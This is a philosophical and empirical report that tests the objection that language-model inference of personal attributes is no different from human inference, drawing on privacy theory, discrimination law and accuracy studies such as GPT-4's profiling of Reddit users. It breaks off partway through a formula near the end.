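# Humans infer personal attributes too: what cost, speed, scale, storage and automatic action change when a language model does it

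## The objection stated as an argument

Attribute inference means using what a person said, wrote or did to draw conclusions about things they did not state, such as their age, origin or income. People do this to each other all the time. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can do it from a few lines of ordinary text, and privacy researchers have described this ability as a threat. A common objection is that this is nothing new, since the model only does what any attentive listener does, and nobody considers attentive listeners a privacy problem.

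Suppose someone posts under a pseudonym in a forum thread about daily commutes. They complain about a nasty intersection on their way to work, where they always get stuck waiting for a hook turn. A hook turn is a right turn started from the left-hand lane, which keeps the middle of the road clear for trams. A stranger who reads the post once lived in Melbourne and associates hook turns with that city more than with anywhere else. She concludes that the author lives there, then scrolls on.

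In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave the same comment to OpenAI's GPT-4 to illustrate an experiment at ETH Zurich on profiling Reddit users. GPT-4 answered Melbourne, and gave as its reason that drivers use the hook turn particularly there. In this report, "the inferrer" means whoever or whatever draws such a conclusion, whether a listener, a firm, a model or an organisation using a model. The stranger and GPT-4 both used the same eighteen words and the same fact about traffic. If the stranger did nothing wrong, it is not obvious what the model, or whoever ran it, did wrong.

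### Privacy as appropriate flow

Any answer needs an account of privacy. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity defines privacy as the flow of information in accordance with the norms of the social context, rather than as secrecy or control over one's own data. An information flow is a transfer with five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle (the condition under which the information passes, such as in confidence, with consent or in exchange).

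*Crowdsourced, Actionable and Verifiable Contextual Informational Norms* (Shvartzshnaider, Tong and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, 2016) describes a patient who tells her doctor about a health problem. She is both sender and subject, the doctor is the recipient, her health is the type of information, and the transmission principle is confidentiality, so the doctor may not pass the information on. If she tells a friend the same thing, the principle might instead be reciprocity, because friends expect to hear about each other's troubles, whereas a patient does not expect to hear about her doctor's. *Integrating Differential Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (Benthall and Cummings, 2024) represents such a norm as a tuple (*s*, *r*, *u*, *a*, *t*), for sender, receiver, subject, attribute and transmission principle. For example, a doctor may send a patient's record to a specialist if the patient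 asks for a referral, but that norm does not permit the doctor to send it without the request. Norms can also change over time. Shvartzshnaider and colleagues describe a presumption in favour of established norms, which gives way when new ones would better serve the purposes of the context.

Inference fits badly into this scheme. The commenter sent a remark about traffic to whoever reads the forum, and there seems to be nothing wrong with that flow. Nobody sent her location. The stranger, or the model, inferred it from the remark and a fact about Melbourne that has nothing to do with her. If we count the commenter as the sender, she sent something she never thought of sending, and what she sent depends on how much each reader knows about Australian driving. If we count the inferrer as the sender, then the stranger who scrolled on sent the location to nobody, and there is no flow to judge.

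Benthall and Cummings raise a related difficulty about machine learning. The theory is built around one subject and one stable piece of information, as when a doctor looks at a patient's record. They ask who the subject is, and what information is changing hands, when the thing transferred is a model trained on many people's data. The hook-turn case suggests that the difficulty already arises with one reader and one remark. It also leaves room for the objection, since a defender of the model can accept the whole theory and still reply that no flow of information was inappropriate.

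### The four premises

Set out in steps, the objection runs like this:

1. People infer one another's attributes constantly.
2. Their doing so is mostly permissible.
3. A model that infers an attribute performs the same operation on the same material.
4. The same operation on the same material deserves the same verdict.

So inference by a model is mostly permissible as well.

This is an argument from parity, and its conclusion can be no stronger than premise 2. The conclusion therefore keeps the qualification "mostly", since wherever it would be wrong for a person to infer something, it would also be wrong to use a model to infer it. Premise 1 proves little by itself, but it makes premise 2 hard to deny, because denying premise 2 means condemning nearly everyone. Rumbold and Wilson (2018), who oppose the objection, give some good examples of everyday inferences in *Privacy Rights and Public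 Information*. You notice a colleague's new clothes and manner and rightly conclude that they are in a new relationship. You gather from a few cues over a family meal that your sister has lost her job. You taste a friend's coq au vin and realise that he did not spend the summer training as a chef, although he said he did.

The clearest published defence is by Mainz (2022), in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, which was written with commercial data analytics in mind rather than chatbots. Mainz defends an "Inference Principle", on which someone who has obtained information legitimately may infer anything they like from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. In his first example, which involves no machine, Smith tells Tom, a doctor, that he is on dialysis. Tom knows from a textbook that people on dialysis have dysfunctional kidneys, so he infers that Smith's kidneys are dysfunctional,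 which Smith had not realised he was revealing. Tom obtained both facts legitimately and then applied a rule of logic, so it is hard to see which step could have wronged Smith.

Mainz then considers a case in which a computer makes the inference. Tim, a data scientist, trains a machine-learning model on public data and discovers that owners of a certain pickup truck are very likely to vote Republican. His neighbour Jones often tells him technical details about that kind of truck, but would rather Tim did not know how he votes. Tim uses the computer to find out. Mainz reaches the same verdict as before, arguing that innocent steps from an innocent start cannot end in a wrong. He compares this with Robert Nozick's theory of justice, in which a distribution of goods is just if it arose by just steps from a just distribution.

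Mainz also argues that merely having a thought violates nobody's rights, but this supports his conclusion about Tom better than his conclusion about Tim, because a program's output is not a thought. He points out that no inference took place in Tim's mind, and he still finds no violation. His argument about machines therefore depends almost entirely on the idea of legitimate steps.

Mainz appeals to what everybody does when he discusses Facebook, which can infer the politics of someone who has no account from the politics of her friends. He argues that if this violated her right to privacy, people would be violating each other's rights all the time, since everyone guesses at politics from the company a person keeps. He says it "makes no principled difference" that Facebook does this to many people, and sometimes more accurately. He allows that Facebook may be acting wrongly in how it *uses*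 the inference, for example to target political advertisements, and that it may have gathered the underlying data illegitimately.

Less careful versions are easy to find. In 2014 the charity Samaritans launched Radar, a web app that scanned the public tweets of people a user followed and alerted the user to signs of distress or suicidal thoughts. According to Rumbold and Wilson, the charity assured users that privacy was not an issue because the data was all public. This is a version of premise 4 that emphasizes "same material". A petition against the app appeared within a couple of days, and Radar was permanently offline nine days after its launch. The anger shows that the parity between reading a tweet and running software over it was far from obvious to the people who wrote the tweets, though it doesn't settle who was right.

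In *LLM-Assisted Deanonymization*, the security writer Schneier (2026) relayed the news that language models can trace anonymous posts to the people who wrote them. A commenter called Jane asked whether this had changed the "fundamental character of anonymity" or had only made the detective's legwork easier. Her question is about identifying people rather than inferring their attributes, but the argument has the same form. She also noted that the people who stand to lose are those whom nobody would previously have paid an investigator to find, which partly answers the objection.

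People often pair this objection with an older legal argument. Technology Liberation Front's *The Problem with Paul Ohm's Suggestion to Regulate Inferences to Protect Privacy* (2011) warned that legislators would struggle to write a clear standard separating allowed inferences from forbidden ones, and that in the United States such a rule could conflict with the First Amendment. This argument supports none of the four premises, because someone can think a particular inference is wrong and still doubt that any statute could identify it.

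### Which premise each reply attacks

Hardly anyone denies that people infer constantly, but it is less clear how widely that premise applies. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Can Infer Personal Details From Anonymous Text* (2023) posed the hook-turn line as a party quiz, and the reporter could infer only that the writer spoke English and was probably old enough to drive. To answer "Melbourne", a stranger has to know the city or look up the term. So premise 1 is true of people taken together, but any given reader might not have drawn the inference that a model draws.

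Rumbold and Wilson dispute premise 2, the claim that ordinary inference is mostly permissible. They argue that people can waive a right to privacy only intentionally. In their example, an actress named Annabel posts her DNA online for research, unaware that a geneticist could use it to identify a rare disorder. She has waived her right to privacy over the DNA but not over the disorder. By the same reasoning, they think that if Sherlock Holmes met Annabel at a party, he would infringe her right merely by trying to deduce her condition from her stories, even if he told no one.

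Rumbold and Wilson accept that result, with qualifications. On their view, nobody has a duty to avoid a conclusion they can't help drawing. The duty covers only what the inferrer has reason to think the person wanted to keep private, and other moral considerations can outweigh it. Mainz objects that if Tim knew in advance that he could not stop himself inferring Jones's politics, he would still have to put his fingers in his ears whenever Jones mentioned the truck. I think the qualifications matter more than this objection, because they permit so many everyday inferences that something close to premise 2 survives. When Rumbold and Wilson do condemn an inference, they condemn it whether a person or a machine makes it.

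Lauritz Munch, whom Mainz cites as a critic, challenges the same premise on different grounds. He sees no good reason to treat learning someone's secrets by statistical inference differently from learning them with an X-ray device. Mainz replies briefly that the statistician, unlike the person with the X-ray device, may have started from legitimately obtained information.

A different kind of evidence counts against premise 3, that the model performs the same operation. In the comments on *Language Models Model Us*, a LessWrong forum post about how much models can infer about an author, one commenter describes giving a personal text to the GPT-4 base model, the version without the later training that turns it into an assistant. The model's continuation included several unusual beliefs that the commenter held but did not think the text had hinted at. The commenter's explanation is that word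 choices carry information, "just not information that humans are attuned to detecting". This is one person's anecdote, and the model also produced beliefs that the commenter did not hold. If the explanation is right, though, the model performs a different operation on the same material. The hook-turn case doesn't support this explanation, because GPT-4 gave the same reason a Melburnian would give. However, another commenter warns that the reasons a model gives may not be the ones behind its answer.

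Most of the resistance is to premise 4, that the same operation on the same material deserves the same verdict. Staab and colleagues call the inference of attributes from text "a task that previously required humans", which comes close to conceding premise 3. They worry that a model does the task so cheaply and quickly that someone can now profile far more people than human investigators could. Willison (2026), in *Profiling Hacker News users based on their comments*, found it "a little creepy" to learn so much about a person so easily, even from comments that the person had freely made public. Another LessWrong commenter finds most reactions to privacy issues overblown, then wonders whether people guard their personal details because they fear manipulation. If so, the possible uses of an inference matter as well as the method behind it.

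Mainz directly contradicts Staab and colleagues here, and both arguments are incomplete. Staab and colleagues show that the cost of inference has fallen, but they don't explain why a cheap inference should be morally worse than an expensive one. Mainz argues that if Facebook were a violator, everyone would be. This follows only if Facebook and everyone else are alike in the relevant respects, which premise 4 was supposed to establish.

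Part of the difficulty is that "operation" can be read narrowly or broadly, and the objection needs premises 3 and 4 to hold on the same reading. If the operation is only inferring that city from these words, premise 3 is plainly true of the hook-turn case, but premise 4 is doubtful, because a locksmith and a burglar perform the same operation when they copy a key. If the operation also includes who is inferring, about how many people, at what cost, and what they keep and do afterwards, premise 4 is hard to deny, but premise 3 is false in many real cases.

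### Two rival answers

One reply to the objection is that model inference differs in kind from human inference. This means that a morally relevant difference would remain even if a model matched a person in accuracy, cost, speed, memory, power to act and scale (the number of people about whom one inferrer draws inferences). For example, a model could have the same knowledge as a Melburnian, take as long and cost as much as a person, read one comment, keep no record of it past the evening and be unable to act on its answer. Anyone who believes in a difference in kind has to find something wrong even with that model's inference.

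The rival answer is that the act is the same but the norms are different. The patient's health problem is the same fact whether her doctor or her employer learns of it, but different norms govern the two flows of information. Similarly, norms that never applied to the stranger scrolling through a forum may apply to a firm that runs a model over it. The same norms might apply if the firm hired a private detective to profile the commenter, so this answer isn't specific to machines. Someone who gives it rejects premise 4 but need not reject premise 3, whereas someone who believes in a difference in kind may reject either.

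The two answers call for different remedies. If a model's inferences differ in kind from a person's, limiting how many people a firm profiles or how long it keeps the results would not remove all of the wrong. If the difference is a matter of norms, a firm might do nothing wrong as long as its model met the conditions that apply to an ordinary listener. Both answers could also be mistaken, in which case the objection stands.

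## The norms people follow when they infer things about each other

According to premise 2 of the objection, people mostly do nothing wrong when they infer one another's attributes. But "inferring" can cover several different acts. Suppose a dinner guest notices that his host has stopped wearing her wedding ring, and concludes that she and her husband have separated. He might look for more evidence, say by slipping upstairs to see whether the husband's clothes are still there. He might mention the ring at the table. If he is also her landlord, he might refuse to renew her lease because he doubts she can pay the rent alone.

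Few people would blame him for the conclusion, because he could hardly have avoided it, but most would object to the trip upstairs, the remark and the lease. Premise 2 is therefore much easier to accept as a claim about forming beliefs than about seeking evidence for them, voicing them or acting on them.

### Leaving it unsaid

In *Behavior in Public Places* (1963), the sociologist Erving Goffman called the courtesy that strangers show each other on a pavement or in a lift "civil inattention". Each looks at the other just long enough to acknowledge them, then looks away to signal that they are not an object of special curiosity. Staring breaks this norm, and so does acting as if the other person were not there. A passer-by can take in a stranger's rough age, class and mood at a glance without breaking the norm, because it governs how he behaves afterwards.

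Goffman's *Stigma*, from the same year, deals with people who have more to lose. He distinguishes the "discredited", whose stigma other people already know about or can see, from the "discreditable", whose stigma has not yet come out. A former psychiatric patient starting a new job is discreditable, and has to decide whom to tell, when, and how much. A colleague who works it out can take that decision away with one remark, or can say nothing and let them both carry on as before. Goffman pointed out that this tact is not purely kind, because it also spares everyone else from finding out how limited their tolerance is.

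In *Concealment and Exposure*, the philosopher Nagel (2002) argues that civilization depends on such reticence, because people with unruly inner lives and conflicting values have to share a limited public space. In one of his examples, two academics meet at a party after one has published a harsh review of the other's book. Each knows that the other knows about the review, but they talk about property prices and their travels, without deceiving anyone. If either mentioned the review, they would have to deal with it immediately, whereas a fact that nobody acknowledges needs no joint response. Nagel also thinks that exposure is harmful in itself, even when nobody disapproves of what is revealed.

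Goffman and Nagel both allow people to know a great deal about each other as long as they keep it to themselves. A program can easily keep quiet, which seems to help the defender of model inference, but the reviewer and the author also go on treating each other as they would have done anyway. Nobody would call the reviewer tactful if he said nothing at the party and then blocked the author's promotion because of something he had guessed about her.

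### Looking harder

Manners also limit how closely people may observe each other. Rumbold and Wilson think that someone who can't help hearing his neighbours' loud argument should still avoid listening closely to the words, and that someone who receives a salacious email by mistake ought not to read it. They also quote the urban writer Jane Jacobs on Joe Cornacchia, who owned a delicatessen on her street and usually kept about a dozen sets of his neighbours' keys for their visitors to collect. He could have learned a lot about who was staying with whom, but Jacobs says people trusted him because he considered it none of his business.

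Rumbold and Wilson argue against Judith Jarvis Thomson, whose 1975 paper *The Right to Privacy* shaped much of the later debate. Thomson thinks that if a couple shout at each other beside an open window, a passer-by who stops to listen does not violate their rights. She thinks his behaviour is at worst "Not Nice", so she still accepts that there is a norm against this kind of eavesdropping.

Similarly, she thinks people waive the right to keep a picture private if they absent-mindedly leave it where a visitor would have to go to some trouble not to see it. Rumbold and Wilson think that only an intentional act can waive a right, so they reply that carelessness can at most make a particular duty impossible to carry out. A visitor who can't avoid seeing the picture has no duty not to see it, but still has a duty not to describe it to others.

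For inferences, the duty covers only what the inferrer has reason to think the person wanted to keep private. Rumbold and Wilson would therefore allow researchers to detect seasonal flu from public tweets, because flu carries no stigma and people who tweet about their symptoms don't seem to mind others knowing. They would not allow detecting suicidal thoughts, which was the purpose of Samaritans Radar. They also exempt judgements of character, because whether someone is wise or modest is for other people to decide and so was never her private information.

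Whether a guess about someone's wishes is reasonable depends on local custom, which creates a problem for minorities. Rumbold and Wilson imagine someone circulating a photograph of a married Orthodox Jewish woman with her hair down. A neighbour in the Lower Galilee should know that she would mind, but a neighbour in an English village might have no idea. Rumbold and Wilson answer that a reasonable person also considers how likely she is to belong to a minority with its own norms. But the villager then has to guess her religion before he can tell what else he may guess about her.

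Mainz has two main replies. First, following Lauritz Munch, he argues that people can waive rights by accident. If consent is something we communicate, we can communicate it without intending to, just as we can say other things we don't mean. Second, he argues that the duty would be absurdly demanding. Suppose Tim, the data scientist with the truck-owning neighbour, lacked the logical skill to infer how Jones votes, and knew that he couldn't stop himself from inferring it once he had that skill. He would then have some obligation not to take an introductory logic course.

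The second reply is weaker than it looks. Rumbold and Wilson hold that other considerations can outweigh a privacy right, so they can say Tim has a slight reason to skip the course and much better reasons to take it. Mainz answers that privacy interests important enough to restrict what people infer in their own heads should not give way so easily. But many real duties give way easily, including most duties of good manners.

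Mainz also considers a version of his dialysis case in which Tom *asks* Smith about the treatment, knowing what he will be able to conclude from the answer, and knowing that Smith neither realises this nor would want him to know. Mainz concedes that we might then hold that Tom obtained the information illegitimately, by deception, so the Inference Principle does not protect him. Even this very permissive account of inference is therefore compatible with a rule against deceiving people into revealing the information an inference relies on.

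Hanin (2022), in *Privacy Rights Forfeiture*, takes a position between the two. He agrees with Rumbold and Wilson that someone who publishes a fact keeps some rights over what follows from it, especially when the inference is sensitive and hard to predict. But he thinks people can lose those rights through carelessness, whatever they intended. On his account, someone forfeits a privacy right through negligence when three things are true:

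- She should have been aware of a somewhat substantial risk that others would learn what she wanted to keep private.
- She failed to take reasonable precautions.
- Given that failure, requiring others to act as if she still had the right would unduly impinge on their interests.

Forfeiture through recklessness differs only in that she knew about the risk and disregarded it.

The third condition explains why the shouting couple have a weak complaint against people walking past, who should not have to cross the road to protect them. It helps someone less if he has to go out of his way to draw the inference, because he could easily leave it alone. Under the first condition, the right depends on what people can be expected to know. The commenter who mentioned a hook turn may have had no reason to think it would reveal her city. If everybody knew that such remarks identify people, Hanin's first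 condition would be easier to meet, and the commenter would have to rely more on the third.

### Whether a belief can wrong someone

All these duties concern things people do, including deliberate efforts to infer something. Some philosophers argue that a belief can also wrong the person it is about, even if the believer never mentions it or acts on it. Rima Basu and Mark Schroeder give the example of a recovering alcoholic, eight months sober, who goes to a reception and is proud of not drinking. A visiting speaker spills wine on the man's sleeve, and his wife smells it when he gets home. He can see from her eyes that she thinks he has started drinking again. Her evidence is good, and she has said nothing, but he feels wronged by what she believes.

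Basu (2021), in *A Tale of Two Doctrines*, calls this "doxastic wronging" ("doxastic" means "to do with belief"). On this view, beliefs partly make up our relationships, so morality can bear on them directly. What the wife thinks of her husband is part of their marriage, even if she never says it. Basu distinguishes this from "moral encroachment", the doctrine that moral considerations can affect whether a belief is justified. On one common version, a belief needs stronger evidence when a mistake would do someone a serious injustice.

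Renée Bolinger uses an argument of this second kind in *The Rational Impermissibility of Accepting (Racial) Generalizations* (2020). Suppose most of the Salvadorans at a school are janitors, and a visitor who meets Jones, a Salvadoran, concludes that he is a janitor too. Bolinger objects that the visitor has *accepted* this conclusion, meaning that he has stopped considering the possibility that Jones is a teacher, even though the statistic may be correct and the conclusion may well be true. The more harm a mistake would do, the more evidence he needs before accepting the conclusion. Mistakes based on generalisations about a group also repeatedly affect the same people, which makes each one worse. The visitor may still think it likely that Jones is a janitor, as long as he doesn't treat the question as settled.

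Much attribute inference relies on generalisations of this sort. One example is "People who mention hook turns live in Melbourne", which seems harmless because being taken for a Melburnian usually has few consequences. A listener who infers someone's ethnicity from her accent, and then her income from her ethnicity, makes the kind of inference that worries Bolinger.

The traditional reply is that only conduct can wrong people. Thomson held that nobody has a right that others not know some fact about them. Someone can violate a man's privacy by looking at him or listening to him, but not by "simply knowing" something about him. Mainz agrees, and compares the case to racist thoughts, which he thinks violate no one's rights until they lead to discriminatory conduct. He accepts that a doctor can have a duty to form a belief about what is wrong with a patient, but says this duty comes from the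 duty to treat the patient.

People have little control over what they believe, which also counts against doxastic wronging. Ross, Markl and colleagues (2026) note in *The Sound of Silencing* that listeners quickly identify an unseen speaker's gender, age and race with reasonable accuracy. It would be odd to say that someone who answers the telephone wrongs the caller by forming these beliefs during the caller's first sentence.

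Even if the belief isn't morally wrong, the caller may still have lost something. *The Epistemology of Privacy* (2025) distinguishes losing privacy from having one's right to privacy violated. On its account, a person loses privacy over a fact when someone else comes to believe it on good enough grounds. Smith therefore has less privacy once Tom has worked out that Smith's kidneys are failing, but this doesn't settle whether Tom has wronged him.

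The alcoholic's case is a persuasive example of doxastic wronging, but it doesn't transfer easily to models. His wife's belief is false, whereas people who worry about inference often worry that others will learn the truth. Her being his wife also matters a great deal. If a belief wrongs someone because of its place in a relationship, then a stranger on a forum who guesses that the man drinks wrongs him less than she does, if at all, and a model with no relationship to him seems to wrong him even less. Defenders of the doctrine could reply that we owe something to strangers too, as fellow human beings. Even so, the doctrine implies that some human inferences are wrong without making model inference look any worse, which is roughly what we would expect if the objection is right.

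### Acting on the guess

The clearest rules concern acting on an inference, and housing shows why they are needed. In *Perceptual and Phonetic Experiments on American English Dialect Identification*, Purnell, Idsardi and Baugh (1999) tested whether landlords treat callers differently because of how they sound. Baugh made all the calls himself. He is African American, grew up in inner-city Philadelphia and Los Angeles, and could speak three dialects: African American Vernacular English, Chicano English (a variety associated with Mexican Americans) and Standard American English.

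Baugh telephoned landlords who had advertised apartments in five parts of the San Francisco area. He called each landlord once in each of three dialects, in varying order and at least half an hour apart. He always opened with the same sentence about the apartment in the paper, but used a different name and return number for each dialect. The outcome was whether he got an appointment to see the apartment. The number of calls listed per area ranged from 87 in Woodside to 310 in San Francisco.

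| Area | White share of population, 1990 | African American Vernacular English | Chicano English | Standard American English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Palo Alto | 31.7% | 79.3% | 61.9% | 57.6% |
| Oakland | 32.5% | 72.0% | 58.3% | 68.7% |
| San Francisco | 53.6% | 63.5% | 53.2% | 71.9% |
| Palo Alto | 84.9% | 48.3% | 31.9% | 63.1% |
| Woodside | 94.7% | 28.7% | 21.8% | 70.1% |

*Share of calls that led to an appointment, by the dialect Baugh used.*

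In Woodside, a man asking about the same flats got an appointment 70 percent of the time when he spoke Standard American English and 29 percent of the time when he spoke African American Vernacular English. In East Palo Alto, he got appointments more often when he spoke African American Vernacular English. Because he made every call himself, differences between speakers' natural voices can't explain the results.

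Baugh could still have been performing exaggerated stereotypes. To check, Purnell and colleagues played recordings of him and 20 other speakers to 421 students. The students identified the ethnicity and gender he intended between 84 and 91 percent of the time, about as often as they did for most of the other speakers. But Baugh knew what the experiment was for, and could have unintentionally sounded warmer in one dialect than in another. His Chicano English may also have stood out more than his African American Vernacular English, so Purnell and colleagues warn against concluding that Hispanic callers face more discrimination than Black callers.

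The experiment also illustrates that acting on a guess can be wrong even when the guess is accurate. A landlord who took the Standard American English caller for a white man was mistaken. One who took the African American Vernacular English caller for a Black man was right, but turning him away because of his race would still be wrong.

The Fair Housing Act forbids American landlords to refuse a tenant because of race or national origin, even if the landlord inferred these from the tenant's voice. In *HUD v. Ross* (1994), the judge found that two women's accents had clearly revealed their national origin to a landlord, who had hung up on one of them after learning that she received welfare and had never returned the other's message. Such cases can be hard to prove. In *HUD v. Cox* (1991), the government argued that a woman speaking over an intercom had recognised a man's race from his voice.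 The judge listened to the man testify and heard only an occasional trace of a Brooklyn accent. He ruled for the defendants, reasoning that intentional discrimination requires knowledge of the person's minority status.

Employment law sometimes restricts what employers can do with a guess about someone. In *EEOC v. Abercrombie & Fitch* (2015), a clothing retailer rejected Samantha Elauf, who had worn a headscarf to her interview. She had not mentioned her religion, but the assistant manager guessed that she wore the scarf for religious reasons and told a superior. The Supreme Court held that an employer who rejects an applicant to avoid accommodating her religious practice can break the law even if he only suspects that she will need the accommodation. The law is less consistent about mistaken guesses. The Americans with Disabilities Act protects people whom an employer wrongly believes to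 have an impairment, but courts have disagreed about whether Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main employment discrimination statute, protects someone whose employer gets their race wrong.

Some of these laws also restrict how people look for evidence. Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, an employer generally may not ask applicants about disabilities before offering them a job. An interviewer who notices a tremor can still draw a conclusion from it, but may not ask what causes it. None of these laws makes it an offence to form the belief.

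### What the norms presuppose

These informal norms suit an inferrer whom the other person can see. Civil inattention requires two people who can see each other, since its purpose is to show someone that you aren't staring. The recovering alcoholic can at least tell his wife about the speaker and the spilled wine, because he was there when she drew her conclusion and could read it in her face. If she had hidden it from him, he would have had no chance to correct it.

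Forgetting also helps, although no rule of manners requires it. The dinner guest will probably have forgotten the ring by spring, or the host will have told him what happened. People find it much easier to stay tactful when they also forget what they left unsaid. We tolerate so much guessing partly because most guesses don't last.

Human inferrers also know few people. Rumbold and Wilson's rule requires an inferrer to consider what each particular person would want to keep private. It is reasonable to ask this of someone thinking about his sister, but doing it for everyone in a city would take a very long time. Congress has similarly left some small-scale dealings to people's own judgement. Title VII applies only to employers with at least fifteen employees, and most of the Fair Housing Act's rules exempt an owner who lives in a building with no more than four homes, though a statute from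 1866 still forbids racial discrimination in housing regardless of the building's size.

People don't always fit this description either. A landlord on the telephone is out of sight, and he may deal with hundreds of applicants. Purnell and colleagues point out that callers may hardly suspect discrimination, because the landlord can say there are no vacancies. A caller who doesn't know someone has drawn a conclusion about her can't dispute it, so good manners offer her little protection. American housing agencies therefore use testers, who pose as applicants and compare the answers they get.

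## How accurately people and models infer attributes

According to premise 3, a model that infers an attribute performs the same operation as a person does on the same material. Comparing their accuracy is one way to test this. If a model could regularly infer things from a remark about traffic that no human reader could, it would be odd to say they were doing the same thing. The premise would also be doubtful if the model did no better than someone who hadn't read the remark, because then it wouldn't be inferring anything.

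An accuracy score depends on the ground truth and the base rate as well as the guesser's skill. The ground truth is the set of answers researchers use to mark the guesses. Those answers sometimes come from the people being judged, but in some studies they are other people's guesses. The base rate is the share of a group that has an attribute. If 90 percent of the people in a room are right-handed, someone who guesses "right-handed" for everyone will be correct 90 percent of the time without looking at anyone.

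### How well strangers guess

In *Evidence for the Reproduction of Social Class in Brief Speech* (2019), Kraus, Torrez and colleagues played recordings of 27 speakers to 229 listeners. The listeners heard each speaker say only seven words and judged whether the speaker had a college education. They were right 55 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent by chance. It is surprising that they could beat chance after seven words, but a listener who relied on such guesses would be wrong almost as often as right. Kraus and colleagues also found that pronunciation conveyed class beyond what the speakers said, so someone who only reads a transcript has less information.

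The students who listened to John Baugh's recordings did far better, but he was deliberately speaking one dialect or another, and dialects differ in many ways at once. People's accuracy depends heavily on the attribute and on how much evidence they get.

People have some trouble inferring even age and gender from writing. For *Why Gender and Age Prediction from Tweets Is Hard*, Nguyen, Trieschnigg and colleagues (2014) built an online game in which thousands of players guessed the age and gender of Twitter users from their tweets alone. More than 10 percent of the users did not write the way the crowd associated with their sex. Players also often guessed that older users were younger than they were. Both errors come from the crowd as a whole rather than a few careless players, so asking more players would only make the wrong answers look more certain.

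Flekova, Carpenter and colleagues ran a similar experiment for *Analyzing Biases in Human Perception of User Age and Gender from Text* (2016) to find which words misled people. They found that people relied on partly inaccurate stereotypes, and that some words made people more confident but no more accurate.

All of these guessers were strangers with little evidence. The everyday inferences that make premise 1 so plausible often come from people who know each other well. A man who realises over a family meal that his sister has lost her job knows from decades of meals how she usually behaves. A model reading forum posts has no such history with the author, so it is fairer to compare it with the players of the Twitter game than with the brother.

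### GPT-4 and the Reddit profiles

The best-known result on models is from 2023, when Staab and colleagues asked nine models to infer eight attributes of the people behind 520 Reddit profiles. The profiles contained 5,814 comments written between 2012 and early 2016. Each model gave three ranked guesses per attribute. GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5 percent of the time, and one of its three guesses was right 95.2 percent of the time. Smaller models did worse. The smallest version of Meta's Llama 2 scored 51 percent, and the largest 66 percent.

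| Attribute | GPT-4's first guess correct |
|---|---|
| Sex | 97.8% |
| Place of birth | 92.7% |
| Relationship status | 91.5% |
| Location | 86.2% |
| Age | 78.3% |
| Occupation | 71.6% |
| Education | 67.8% |
| Income | 62.5% |

The figure for income is based on only 40 cases, and GPT-4 tended to answer "low income" where the labelled answer was "no income". The figure for location is more impressive than a direct comparison with the figure for sex suggests, because GPT-4 had to name a place without a list of options.

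However, Staab and colleagues labelled the Reddit profiles themselves, without asking the users. They read the profiles, wrote down what they could conclude, and rated each conclusion from 1 to 5 for certainty and difficulty. They tested the models only on the 1,066 conclusions of which they were at least "quite certain". While labelling, they could see which forum each comment came from and could use a search engine for the hardest cases, whereas GPT-4 was given only the comments.

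The 85.5 percent measures how often GPT-4 agreed with researchers who had more information than it did. If GPT-4 correctly placed a user in Perth whom the researchers had wrongly placed in Sydney, its answer counted as wrong. The researchers score 100 percent by definition, so the test can show that a model came close to careful human readers but not that it surpassed them.

The labels also cover only some of the attributes. Eight attributes for 520 people would make 4,160 labels, but the researchers produced only 1,184, and only 53 of these concerned income. If they couldn't tell from a profile what its author earned, they gave it no income label, and GPT-4's guess about that person's income didn't count towards its score. The researchers had also picked comments from 381 forums where people were likely to reveal personal details. They rated 872 of the 1,184 labels in the two easiest grades,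 and the easiest grade included comments that more or less stated the attribute, so some of these labels didn't really test inference.

Staab and colleagues tested this last point by running the comments through a commercial tool that removes names, places, dates, ages and similar details. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85 to 44 percent on the easiest grade, but only from 69 to 62 percent on the hardest. It still named the right location about 55 percent of the time after the tool had deleted every place it detected. A good part of the original score therefore came from details stated outright, but GPT-4 was clearly also inferring attributes from the remaining text.

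GPT-4 may have done better than the researchers in one respect. The researchers could assign 51 labels only because they saw the name of the forum, such as a forum for Houston residents, and GPT-4 got many of these right from the text alone. Either the comments contained clues that the researchers missed, or GPT-4 made some lucky guesses at large cities.

### Marking the guesses against independent answers

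To find out whether models are more accurate than people, researchers need ground truth that doesn't come from human readers. Staab and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on the 2018 edition of PAN, a yearly author-profiling competition that supplies true labels, and it beat every earlier entry by a wide margin. *Language Models Model Us* used essays from dating profiles, whose writers had filled in their own details, and found that the older GPT-3.5 could often infer their gender, education and ethnicity. Both results compare models with the truth or with other programs, so they don't show how well a person would have done on the same texts.

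Some of the best evidence that machines can infer attributes better than people comes from identifying a writer's native language. Zhang and Salle (2023), in *Native Language Identification with Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4 essays that candidates had written for an English exam. GPT-4 named the right native language, out of eleven, for 91.7 percent of them. The essays were spread evenly over the languages, so always guessing the same one would have scored about 9 percent. Malmasi, Tetreault and Dras (2015), in *Oracle and Human Baselines for Native Language Identification*, had earlier given human readers an easier version of the task, with only five languages. Some readers achieved modest results, but none beat the researchers' own program, which was much older than GPT-4. That was a small pilot study with different essays, so its scores can't be compared directly with GPT-4's.

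In *IP-Dialog*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared people and models using a collection they built of short conversations between a user and an assistant. Each conversation was designed to hint at attributes such as age, profession, health or personality without stating them. Two annotators inferred the attributes in 100 samples at least as well as one of Meta's Llama models, but less well than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were leading models in 2024. Peng and colleagues concluded that models have an advantage in tasks that require attention to small details and wide knowledge of the world.

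This ground truth is independent of human guesses, because the researchers chose the attributes before the conversations existed. But GPT-4o wrote the users' lines, and it revised each line until it judged that the line reflected the intended attribute. In one sample line, meant to suggest a disagreeable person, the user complains that libraries are boring. A reader who doesn't associate disliking libraries with being disagreeable will get that one wrong. Another model, trained on much the same text as GPT-4o, may well share the association.

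Human reviewers agreed that 92 percent of the lines fitted their attributes, so people could recognise most of the hints when they saw the answer. Doing so is much easier than inferring the attribute from the line alone. The comparison may therefore measure how closely each reader's assumptions about people match GPT-4o's, as much as how accurate those assumptions are.

### What an accuracy score is made of

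Even independent ground truth leaves a problem. Al Ameen (2026), in *Reading Is Not Leaking*, points out that a reader's score mixes up how much a record gives away with how well the reader reads it, and adds a bonus for lucky guesses. He separates them with a formula:

accuracy = leakage rate × reading accuracy + lucky guessing

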